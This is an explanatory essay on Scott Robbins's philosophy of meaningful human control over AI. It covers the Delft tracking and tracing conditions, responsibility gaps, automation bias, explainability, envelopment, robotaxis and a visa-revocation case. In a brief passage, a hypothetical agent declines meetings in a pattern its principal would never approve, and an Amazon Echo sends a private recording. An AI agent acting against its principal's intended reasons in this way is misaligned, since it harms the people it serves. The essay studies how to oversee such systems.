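# Scott Robbins on Meaningful Human Control over AI

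## The demand for meaningful human control and the Delft account of it

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have more than nominal control over automated systems, usually enough to make someone responsible for what those systems do. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, hiring software and AI agents.

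"The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control", a 2023 paper by Scott Robbins, a philosopher of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines the phrase word by word to show how many people, objects and standards of control it can refer to. In other papers, Robbins defends the stronger claim that people should not delegate value judgments to machines. Robbins received a doctorate in 2021 from Delft University of Technology, which is also the source of an influential account of human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for such control. Robbins's 2023 paper treats their proposal as one of many readings of the phrase.

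### A phrase from the weapons debate

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British organisation that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. The phrase "meaningful human control" came a year later, in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British government policy. *Killer Robots* made the ban part of a broader argument that international law should contain a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under such control.

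That left open what such control is. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked the diplomats who discuss these weapons under a UN treaty at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. Article 36 (2015) set a minimum in a briefing for British members of parliament, writing that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. A year later, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 made this one of two premises behind the demand. The first premise is that people broadly reject machines that apply force with no human control at all. The second is that pressing "fire" on a computer's indication, without clarity or awareness, is not control in any substantive sense.

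Suppose an operator's screen shows a red square and a prompt to shoot. She cannot see the target, does not know which sensor readings produced the square, and has a few seconds to decide. She causes the shot and could refuse, but she has nothing to base a refusal on, so she will shoot almost every time she is prompted. The attacks will be the ones the machine would have carried out without her, and her presence mainly adds someone to blame.

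People agreed on that minimum but not on the rest. Article 36 had asked for control "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people were dropping those words, so that some took the demand to concern the weapon, others its critical functions, and others each attack. Roff and Moyes accepted much of this openness. They treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept needs further collective definition. They listed things that increase control (predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability) but left it to politics to decide where to draw the final line. States have not yet drawn it. Farge reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) that on 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to more talks aimed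 at new rules by 2028 but left open whether these would be binding, after the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding rules that about 100 countries wanted.

### Responsibility gaps and rules that nobody wrote

Much of the worry behind the demand for meaningful human control is about responsibility gaps, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, writing about automata that learn, and Robert Sparrow used it in 2007 to argue against autonomous weapons.

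Herman Veluwenkamp (2022), a philosopher at Delft, reconstructs Sparrow's argument as follows. The just conduct of war requires that someone can appropriately answer for the deaths in it. If an AI weapon does what we would normally call a war crime, we could hold responsible its designers and programmers, the commanding officer, or the machine itself. Sparrow finds all of these options unattractive and concludes that nobody should send such weapons to war.

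Some philosophers deny that there are any such gaps. Veluwenkamp answers that control would still be needed if they were right, because one would still want the *correct* person to have the control that responsibility requires. He also distinguishes whether anyone is responsible from whether we can find out who is, two questions that are often confused. An officer might be fully responsible for a death even though no one can establish it, because too many people were involved or the software is too obscure.

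Machine learning makes both questions harder. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a program turns down every loan applicant under 21, somebody wrote that condition, and a colleague can find the line and ask why it is there. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can read it off the numbers. People then cannot tell which considerations produced an output, a problem called opacity.

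A system can be accurate and still rely on a bad rule that its test results don't reveal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the case of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies in photographs without error. It relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures did not, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) explain how the features behind the wolf mistake affect responsibility in more serious cases. A system that keeps learning from the world will behave in ways that no one can predict precisely, and even its programmer may be unable to explain a decision. Users tend to overestimate it, and some of the people it affects, such as pedestrians near an automated car, never chose to be involved with it. A responsibility gap arises in roughly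 this way, when neither the maker nor the user could foresee the harm.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the demand for human control lacked a theory of control, so they drew one from compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist need not conclude that handing a decision to a machine by itself destroys responsibility for it, which might follow if responsibility depended on an uncaused power that only humans have.

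They draw in particular on the theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control first requires that the mechanism leading to the action be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, if there were strong reasons to do otherwise, the mechanism would lead her to recognise them and act on them. An agoraphobic's mechanism fails this test if he sees someone in need of help across the street and knows he ought to go, but cannot leave the house.

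The mechanism must also be the person's own. She has to see, based on appropriate evidence, that her decisions have effects in the world and that others may react morally to her because of them. Brainwashing prevents this ownership, but tossing a coin over an important matter does not, since someone who knowingly relies on a coin has to accept that others will hold her responsible for the result.

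Fischer and Ravizza's theory was about what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it by counting an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. That mechanism may then include several people with a lot of software between them, so each of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements has to be reformulated.

### Tracking and tracing

The Delft account turns responsiveness to reasons into its tracking condition. A system is under meaningful human control only if people can show and check that it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software or machinery separate a human from the final effect.

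The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P when four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The last two conditions distinguish knowing from being right by luck. A weapon system tracks the presence of children at a target if it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the system's behaviour to vary with people's moral reasons in the same way. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and if they do, the system's behaviour has to change too. The reliability they require depends on the purpose and need not be perfect, so a system that works with probabilities can qualify.

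The reasons have to be human, but they can belong to designers, legislators and policy-makers as well as the operator. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, not its driver's private interpretation of them.

The Delft account turns the ownership condition into a tracing condition. Theorists of responsibility already use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though she was in no state to control the car when it happened. She is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. The Delft version requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions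 toward them because of those effects and their role.

Meaningful human control requires both conditions. A system that fails tracking is like a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug, whose mind causes the behaviour but does not rationally control it. A system that fails tracing is like a victim of manipulation, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that systems are outside meaningful human control if nobody can trace their actions back to a person's understanding and endorsement, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

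Neither condition mentions a person at the controls. The two philosophers therefore disagreed with critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro, who wanted a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. M. Roorda had argued instead that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control in the morally relevant sense can work through technology and at a distance, but they did not agree that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Making her legally responsible does not give her the knowledge to judge these things. The two philosophers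 still came close to the critics' view of the weapons of 2018, concluding that a robot that could start an attack unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

One of their own examples can illustrate both conditions. A ship's missile defence classes an incoming Exocet as friendly because allies use that type of missile, although the enemy fired this one. The commanders' reason is to stop enemy missiles, but the system responds to the make of the missile, which usually indicates whose side it is on but doesn't here. Because the system misses a morally relevant fact, it also fails to act on the commanders' reason, so tracking fails.

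The example can be extended to illustrate tracing by adding the people from another of their cases. The programmers know that the system relies on missile type, but assume that the navy will handle any moral decisions about its use. The officers know that those decisions are theirs, but because they lack training, they believe that the system can tell friend from foe. Nobody means any harm, but there is a responsibility gap because no single person has all the necessary knowledge, even though the group does.

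The navy has other remedies besides putting a sailor at a trigger. It could train its officers until at least one of them understands what the system really sorts by, and it could confine the system to waters where no enemy has an allied type of missile. Tracing would then hold, and tracking might hold in those waters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend this sort of remedy. They say a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists away from it.

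### Whose reasons, and what kind

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack precisely because of the advantage this brings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that tracking and tracing are both satisfied, since the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander is plainly culpable. This is a sensible conclusion about responsibility, but it fits less well with the tracking condition, which concerns the *moral* reasons relevant in the circumstances. If a wish for military advantage counts as one of those reasons, nearly any weapon that does what its user wants will meet the condition.

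Later work has had to specify which reasons count. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019) arranged reasons by their distance from the action. In their example, quoted by Veluwenkamp, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the highway, but also because she plans to get home and wants to sleep early and do well at work the next day. The intention to steer is a near, or "proximal", reason, and the plans and general goals are far, or "distal", ones. A car might respond to every near reason and still fail to respond to a far one, such as the wish to get home safely and not just fast.

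Veluwenkamp objected that intentions and plans, whether near or far, are the wrong things to track because they belong with *motivating* reasons, the considerations that move someone to act. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day, believing that it will rain, has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that Fischer and Ravizza's theory needs normative reasons, because an addict who takes a drug also acts on a motivating reason but lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping. This seems right, and it would change the verdict on the unlawful attack. The weapon responds to the commander's motivating reasons but not to the reasons against firing, so tracking fails, although the commander remains as guilty as before.

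The correction creates a problem, because on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a normative reason for one person is a reason for everybody. On those theories, the operator and the designer have the same reasons, so finding out which reasons a system tracks cannot tell us who is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to let tracing alone settle responsibility. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the right reasons and facts, no matter whose reasons they are. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control (2025)* adds that reasons may fail to settle what should happen, a problem for both the tracking and tracing conditions that his solution does not remove.

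Engineers need something more definite to build, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties for them. First, people should explicitly define the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate. This range is narrower than the range in which it can operate, since even a hammer can be used as a weapon. Second, the people and the software should work with compatible representations of the task and of each other. Third, nobody should carry more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify. Fourth, explicit links should connect what the software does to people who know that they are responsible for it. These properties are easier to use than the original conditions, but a designer still has to settle whose moral reasons are relevant.

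AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on someone's behalf, pose a new problem for the account. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is defensible on its own, but over a week most of the refusals go to students asking for supervision, a pattern she would never have approved. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing the overall pattern afterwards may be too late to help the students.

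They propose that she set a "normative agenda" beforehand: the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In Delft terms, the agenda puts her far reasons into a form that the agent can track. It also gives them a reply to Veluwenkamp, because the reasons in it attach to her roles. For example, she has a duty to mentor these students because she is their supervisor, even if the value of mentoring concerns everyone.

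Baum and colleagues' view of responsibility departs further from the 2018 paper. They hold the group leader answerable for harm even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable means owing others an explanation and a justification, but not necessarily deserving blame. This closes the responsibility gap for a neglected student who wants an account of what happened. But Sparrow asked who can justly bear responsibility for a killing, and in that case an explanation may not be enough. The proposal also depends on people being able to compare an agent's conduct with the agenda and reliably correct it. Baum and colleagues conclude that where current systems do not allow this, high-risk deployments should be postponed until they do.

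## Robbins's doctoral work on which tasks machines should be given, 2018 to 2021

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what would put an autonomous system under human control. Robbins came to think that people should first ask which tasks to give such systems at all. As an analogy, Robbins (2021) points out in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* that nobody installs security cameras in children's bedrooms and then drafts rules to protect the children's privacy.

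The book is Robbins's doctoral thesis, much of which had already appeared in journal articles. The examining committee included Van den Hoven and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, whose work on drone operators Robbins uses. Robbins told Delta, TU Delft's magazine, that counter-terrorism was a good subject because its goal is unquestionably good, which leaves the means open to debate.

### Requirements for the machine and places for a human

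Robbins divides the existing proposals for control into two groups. Technology-centred proposals set requirements for the system. They include machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can reason morally, and explainable AI, which tries to make systems produce reasons for their outputs. Human-centred proposals involve a person in the process. The person may be "in the loop", where nothing happens until they approve an output, or "on the loop", where the system acts unless they stop it.

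Robbins also puts the Delft conditions in the technology-centred group. They don't fit well there, since the tracing condition concerns what people must understand, and Robbins is much gentler on them than on the other proposals.

The main objection to machine ethics is that it gives machines the decisions people most need to control, such as whom to shoot or detain. Robbins calls this giving up on the problem. In a chapter written with the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, Robbins also examines researchers' reasons for building moral machines. Some researchers had argued that machines will inevitably work where lives are at stake and will therefore need to reason morally. Robbins and van Wynsberghe reply that a machine can work in such a place without making moral decisions. For example, software might flag a satellite image as a possible terrorist training camp and alert an analyst,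 who sees that it shows a wedding and drops the matter.

Robbins and van Wynsberghe argue that preventing robots from hurting people, which others had hoped moral reasoning would do, is a matter of safety design, like putting a blade guard on a lawnmower. People would also need an agreed standard of moral truth to tell whether machines reason about morality better than humans do, as some hope they will. The pair call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

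The wedding example depends on an analyst who judges the picture independently. Robbins's objection to human-centred control is that people often don't. People with an automated aid do better than people without one when the aid is right. When it is wrong they do worse, even with the same evidence, an effect known as automation bias. In assimilation bias, people fit what they see into a story that the machine has suggested. Sharkey describes a drone operator who, after software has recommended a strike, watches people load bales of hay onto a truck and thinks they are loading rifles. Confirmation bias also affects judgment, because someone who hears that a man has a gun will look for the gun and not for signs that he is unarmed.

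A person on the loop also becomes less ready to step in. Robbins imagines someone whose self-driving car has made no mistakes in six months. She will probably have stopped watching closely, and if the car swerves, she will have no time to work out whether it is avoiding a crash or causing one. Robbins still wants people to monitor automated systems, but he thinks it is disingenuous to hold them responsible after a failure. For this reason, he rejects Tesla's policy of doing so.

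This shows that human checks are weaker than they look, but not that they are worthless. Their value depends largely on whether the person can find out the truth without the machine. If a scanner reports a weapon, a security officer can open the bag. An analyst whose software labels a stranger a terrorist has no comparable way to check, and she knows that the software has processed far more data than she has.

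### The catch in asking for explanations

An explanation might give the analyst what she lacks. By 2019, when Robbins first published this part of the argument, many companies, campaign groups and academics were asking for "explicable" AI, so that people could learn which considerations led to an output.

Robbins thinks the demand for an explanation should apply to particular actions and decisions, not to AI in general. When his daughter hits her brother, she owes an explanation, but when she suddenly starts to dance, she does not. It would be odd to require children in general to be explicable. Similarly, a bank's fraud detector needs no explanation if it only blocks a card until the customer confirms the payment. Putting someone on a terrorist watch list does need one, whether software or an analyst makes the decision.

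That leaves the decisions that do need explaining. Here Robbins finds a Catch-22, which one can set out as follows:

1. Some decisions can harm people so seriously that someone must be able to justify them.
2. If a machine-learning system makes such a decision, people control it only if they can check the considerations behind it.
3. To check those considerations, people must already know which ones are acceptable.
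4. If people know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning.
5. So for these decisions, machine learning is either outside human control or unnecessary.

The problem is what it means to "know which considerations are acceptable". In one of Robbins's own examples, software puts someone on a watch list and outputs the explanation that the person is Muslim, lives in a poor neighbourhood and likes *The Godfather*. Anyone can see that a taste in films is no reason to restrict a person's freedom. Seeing this doesn't require a full list of the considerations that would justify a restriction, let alone the weights and thresholds that a programmer would have to choose.

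If knowing just means recognising a bad reason when one sees it, the third premise is plausible but the fourth is false. If it means having a complete procedure for making the decision, the fourth is true but the third is false. Robbins's discussion of skin cancer supports this distinction, since doctors can classify moles by looking at them but find it hard to describe malignant ones.

A partial reply is that ruling out bad reasons does not supply good ones. Suppose the explanation had mentioned only that the person often uses an encrypted messaging service. The analyst might find nothing improper in this and still have no justification for putting the person on the list. To approve the decision, rather than just not object to it, she needs some idea of which reasons would be sufficient. The Catch-22 is therefore a serious problem where a decision needs a positive justification, but much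 less of one where people mainly want to exclude improper grounds, as when a lender checks that its software is not using race.

Robbins accepts that people can learn from explanations. If the watch-list software relied on searches for a material that analysts had never thought dangerous, they could investigate, discover that it is useful for making bombs, and add it to their own rules. People would then get ideas from the software but still make the decisions themselves. But Robbins denies that this makes explicability a moral requirement. Philosophers still disagree about that. Buijsman (2026) argues for requiring it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

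Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that need an explanation. He mostly leaves open which decisions those are, though he suggests at the end of the thesis that they are value judgments with morally significant consequences.

### Why a system has to work first

Machine learning may do a task badly even if the task needs no explanation. Robbins imagines 1,000 people who buy plane tickets to the same destination, 20 of whom are terrorists. Software that labels everybody harmless would find no terrorists but would still be 98% accurate, because it would be right about the other 980 people.

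Suppose that better software flags ten people, nine of whom are terrorists. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are terrorists, is 90%. Its recall, the share of terrorists it flags, is only 45%, because it misses 11 of the 20. Its accuracy is 98.8%, hardly better than the useless version's. Engineers can usually raise the recall only by flagging more innocent passengers. How far they should go is partly a moral question, since flagging innocent people leads to wrongful arrests and missing terrorists lets attackers through.

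The example makes the software look better than it would in practice, because real terrorists are far rarer than one passenger in 50. Robbins uses an estimate of 100,000 terrorists worldwide, or roughly one person in 75,000. If a system caught nine in ten terrorists and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, then among 75,000 ordinary travellers it would flag about 75 innocent people and, most likely, the one terrorist.

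This rarity also means developers have few examples to train on. Terrorists also change their habits, for instance by swapping SIM cards, once they learn what the authorities look for. A system trained on past cases may therefore miss the next ones. A more basic problem, Yee argues in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, is that the definitions of "terrorist" now used in AI are hard to justify. Without a sound definition, nobody can say how many of the ten flags were correct.

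Robbins suggests treating efficacy as a necessary condition of meaningful human control. The connection is not obvious, because a person can have complete control over a useless tool. Robbins also writes that an ineffective algorithm would be unethical to use however much control people had over it, which makes efficacy sound like a separate requirement. The tracking condition is a better reason to connect efficacy with control. If officers want to stop terrorists but their software picks out passengers almost at random, its outputs do not respond to the officers' reasons, so the officers also lack control in the Delft sense.

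### Envelopment

Robbins proposes limiting a machine to a setting and task that people know enough about. In robotics, a robot's "envelope" is the three-dimensional space that it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the idea to explain why some machines succeed. A dishwasher works well because its makers built a closed box around a simple mechanism, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink would have to tell plates from tablet computers. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) made envelopment a condition of acceptability rather than success, arguing that people should use an opaque system only if they can envelop it.

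To do that they need to know five things, which Robbins illustrates with software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest:

- The function is what the system is for. This one helps the operator to notice a possible cardiac arrest.
- The inputs are the data it receives, here the live sound of the call.
- The outputs are everything it can do. It can report that the voice pattern is associated with cardiac arrest or that it is not.
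- The boundaries are the situations in which people expect it to work, in this case emergency calls.
- The training data are the examples it learned from. Robbins does not describe them for this system, but a call centre would want to know, for example, which languages and accents they included.

With this knowledge, people can work out the possible outcomes without understanding how the software recognises a cardiac arrest. A correct alarm may save a life, while a false one may send out an ambulance unnecessarily. If the software misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins argues, the call proceeds as it would have without the software. According to the thesis, the software was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

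The claim about missed cases is hasty because, as Robbins's supervisor, Seumas Miller, pointed out, operators may come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. They would then miss cases they would once have caught. This is another example of automation bias, and it means that an envelope has to cover the people around a machine as well as its inputs and outputs. The software may still be worth using, but a call centre would have to test operators and software together to find out.

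Robbins says that envelopment helps to meet the Delft tracing condition, and this seems right. Tracing requires someone to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, but not how it reached a particular output. The five items are a good start on that understanding.

Tracking is harder to combine with envelopment. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that classes someone as a terrorist because the person downloads a jihadist magazine and searches for ways to evade surveillance. A human analyst might agree until she learns that the suspect is writing a PhD on counter-terrorism. To track the relevant reasons, the system would have to change its output too, but it can't do so unless the PhD is among its inputs. Countless other innocent explanations might also matter, such as the suspect being a journalist or a worried parent. Narrow inputs make a system easier to understand,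 but they also leave out facts like these. The two conditions fit together best when few facts bear on the output, as with the sound of a cardiac arrest, so whether a system can meet both depends largely on the task it is given.

### Robotaxis and general-purpose agents

Robbins used self-driving cars as an example of machines for which nobody could reasonably create an envelope. According to his 2019 article, the envelope would have to be a zone with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Road signs would send signals to the cars, and the cars would be unable to leave the zone.

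Robotaxis have since spread without any of those changes to the streets. In March 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in about ten US cities, up from 50,000 in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). At the start of 2025 it had commercial service in only three cities (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) describes freeway rides in three areas and early preparations for more than 20 additional cities.

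The cars keep to defined service areas, which are envelopes in the old robotics sense of a space the machine can reach. These areas do not meet the 2019 standard for an envelope, because anything that happens on a city street can still happen in front of the car. Their boundaries also move. In one expansion, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five places, including Los Angeles and Nashville. Floridi had expected driverless vehicles to succeed only as their surroundings became more suitable for them, and half a million weekly rides among human drivers are strong evidence against that.

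They don't settle Robbins's question of whether the cars are acceptable. Robbins wrote that no utilitarian calculation could remove the disturbing thought that a car might hit a pedestrian for unknown reasons, so a good safety record would not fully answer the question. But Robbins also denied that a machine with infinite combinations of inputs is always unacceptable, and said that we simply must know that this is the situation.

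These passages imply different requirements for an envelope. If it has to exclude the unexpected, robotaxis fail. If it only has to give people enough knowledge to decide, a fixed service area helps a good deal, because the company and regulators can count how often the cars go wrong there before allowing them elsewhere. The second requirement is easier to defend, since human drivers also meet situations nobody foresaw, but it is less distinctive and comes close to requiring good testing.

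General-purpose AI raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Robbins acknowledged that envelopment would rule out general AI, which would perform many tasks with varied outputs and unlimited inputs, but replied that it was "not even on the horizon". He compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat. His forecast was wrong about these features. People now use general-purpose agents for programming, research and correspondence, often all in the same day, and the inputs can be almost anything.

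Robbins also makes a moral claim about general AI. He writes that if the argument of his thesis is sound, artificial general intelligence "should be considered a non-starter", because people should build machines that help them to be morally responsible rather than machines that remove human responsibility. The existence of general-purpose agents does not refute this claim about what people ought to build, but it makes the claim much harder to accept. The failed forecast had also been a reason for not working out what to do if such systems arrived.

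Robbins considers a machine about which we know only that it has spinning blades and swinging hammers, and allows that people could use it in the protected arena of the television show *Robot Wars*. This suggests that a company could envelop an agent's deployment even if it cannot envelop the underlying model. For example, it might let the agent read one calendar and suggest meeting times, but not send anything. Robbins discussed an early case where such limits were missing. In 2018 an Amazon Echo mistook parts of a couple's private conversation for commands and sent a recording to one of the husband's employees.

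Limits of this kind prevent some harms better than others. The research-group leader in Baum and colleagues' example could restrict her agent to accepting and declining meetings, and it could still turn away the students who most need her. She would have allowed for each output, but a list of possible outputs would not have revealed the pattern she failed to foresee.

Using a machine without an envelope also seems unlikely to remove human responsibility. On the theory behind the Delft account, someone who knowingly decides an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. Someone who releases an agent without knowing what it might do seems to be in a similar position, and we might well call her reckless. Robbins could reply that blaming her afterwards is no substitute for control over what the agent does.

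## The 2023 paper and its thirteen meanings of human control

The demand for human control leaves open which people should have it and what they should control. In the 2023 paper, Robbins collects possible answers by taking the phrase "meaningful human control" one word at a time. He wants to survey the ways people can lose control of AI, not to find the phrase's true meaning. He thinks designers and companies too often deal with one of these ways and leave out the others.

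The paper's three main parts, one for each word, contain thirteen subsections, each on a different meaning:

| Word | What it may pick out | An example from Robbins |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | Qualified people | Someone with medical training could oversee software that reads X-rays. Robbins could not. |
| Meaningful | Effective control | Drivers need 8 to 15 seconds on average to grasp the situation after a car alerts them to take over. |
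| Meaningful | The things that matter in life | Software that helps a film studio choose films to fund also helps decide what art is worth. |
| Human | A human-like style | Chess commentators distinguish "engine moves" from human ones. |
| Human | The designer | Google's engineers objected to building AI for a Pentagon project. |
| Human | The operator | Someone must be able to check and correct a "high-risk" label. |
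| Human | The subject | A cyclist cannot catch the eye of a self-driving car. |
| Human | The government | Lawmakers can set duties for risky systems and ban the worst. |
| Control | Training data | Of 2,436 skin-cancer images with a recorded skin colour, ten showed darker skin. |
| Control | Inputs | Hiring software that reads social media may pick up that a woman plans to have children. |
| Control | Outputs | Calling a person high-risk has moral consequences that finding an object in a picture does not. |
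| Control | The limits of AI's use | People do not use chainsaws in daycare centres. |
| Control | The good life | Pupils may force smiles so that software counts them as engaged. |

Some of these readings are strange, such as control by meaningful humans. Hardly anyone who asks for meaningful human control wants that, and Robbins accepts that most writers use "meaningful" to describe the control. Even the strange readings point to real problems, though. If a hospital let an untrained clerk overrule its X-ray software, a human would be in control, but the patients might well be worse off.

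### Where the weapons debate fits

Robbins says the debate on autonomous weapons focuses on one combination of meanings, the operator's effective control over the outputs. His example is the work of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who argue that humans should stop a malfunctioning weapon from doing harm, answer for breaches of international law, and make the decisions that affect anyone's life, body or property. Robbins calls this narrow because many people besides operators need control, and they need it over much more than outputs.

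The combination fits the officer who presses "fire" whenever a screen prompts her, but it fits the debate as a whole less well. In a leaflet that Robbins quotes, Article 36 asks that users control where a weapon operates, for how long and against what targets, along with other aspects of its design. Campaigners for a treaty want governments to limit the use of AI. Even the Google engineers, whom Robbins cites as an example of designers exercising control, were objecting to military work.

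The table is more useful for showing what people in that debate disagree about. Asaro demands a decision on each attack, which is control over outputs, while the targeting procedures that Roorda relied on are closer to control over the limits of a weapon's use. The table also helps with cars. Tesla instructs Autopilot drivers to be ready to take over, which gives them control over the outputs, but that control is ineffective in an emergency because drivers need seconds to understand what is happening.

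### The case of Eyal Weizman

Robbins's main example of control in name only concerns Eyal Weizman, an Israeli-born British architect whose research group, Forensic Architecture, investigates war crimes and other state violence. In February 2020, two days before Weizman was due to fly to Miami for an exhibition of the group's work, the US embassy in London emailed him that his visa waiver had been revoked. Weizman recounts in *The algorithm is watching you* that the email gave no reason and no opportunity to appeal.

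At the embassy, an officer told Weizman that "the algorithm" had identified a security threat. The officer did not know what had triggered it. He suggested that it might be Weizman's activities, contacts, travel or hotels, or some pattern among them, and asked for 15 years of travel history, including who had paid. The officer said the investigators could work faster if Weizman named the contacts who might have triggered the algorithm. Weizman refused because people trust him with sensitive information.

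Robbins writes that the company DataRobot developed the algorithm under contract to the US Department of Homeland Security. The Intercept's *Homeland Security Algorithm Revokes U.S. Visa of War Crimes Investigator Eyal Weizman* (2020) does not support this. According to the article, the department paid DataRobot $200,000 in 2018 to test models for spotting high-risk passengers, but it does not connect those models to Weizman. The evidence that any algorithm flagged him is Weizman's account of the officer's remark. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, another group of open-source investigators, speculated that hostile activists had sent in false complaints. Robbins's argument can still hold despite this uncertainty, because the officer could not explain the decision, whatever its cause.

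The officer may have been fully qualified for visa work and still lacked effective control, since no training would have revealed to him what the software had found. Robbins treats him as the operator, but the waiver was gone before the interview, and there is no sign that he could have prevented that. If he couldn't, the public does not know who the operator or the designer was.

As the subject, Weizman could not contest a reason he had not been given. The only remedy the officer offered would have required him to give up his privacy and that of his contacts. Giving one party more control can also reduce another's here. If officials published their criteria, honest travellers could challenge mistakes, but attackers could learn what to avoid.

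Government control did not protect him either, since the government was both using the system and making the rules for it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In July 2026, however, the European Union postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for uses on the European Commission's high-risk list, such as the automated examination of visa applications, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article is mainly about operators, who must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, override an output and stop the system. A traveller in Weizman's position would benefit only if the operator used those powers well.

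The meanings under "control" point to other weaknesses. Weizman told The Intercept that investigators like him need very varied networks, with sources in places such as Syria, Gaza and Pakistan. Like the PhD student in Robbins's thesis, an investigator may look like a threat if the inputs leave out the purpose of those contacts. A system with a human-like style of control would take that purpose into account. Training data could cause the same mistake if it included few investigators or journalists among the harmless travellers, and no outsider can check whether it did.

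The output is also hard to check. Robbins points out that once someone labelled high-risk is locked up, nobody can find out whether they would have committed another crime. Refusing someone entry has a similar effect. One response is to limit the use of such software, for instance by letting it prompt an inquiry but not revoke a waiver.

The two broadest meanings concern what happens outside the embassy. If officials accept the label, software helps decide who counts as dangerous, which is one of the things that matter in life. People may also change how they live. Robbins says some already keep quiet about politics for fear of being denied a visa, and an investigator might avoid witnesses for the same reason.

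### Is the Delft account about human-like control?

Robbins's most questionable choice is to classify the Delft account as human-like control. He quotes its tracking condition, that a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and observes that a system could meet it with no human involved in a particular decision. The control would then lie in the machine's ability to respond to reasons as people do. Robbins considers building such systems a task for machine ethics, and doubts that such control is desirable or even possible. He concludes that the Delft paper covers "a very narrow interpretation" of meaningful human control.

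Robbins is right about tracking on its own. But he quotes only the first of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, though he mentions that there are two. The second, tracing, requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. A machine that reasoned about morality as well as any human, but that nobody understood, would have human-like control in Robbins's sense and still fail the tracing condition.

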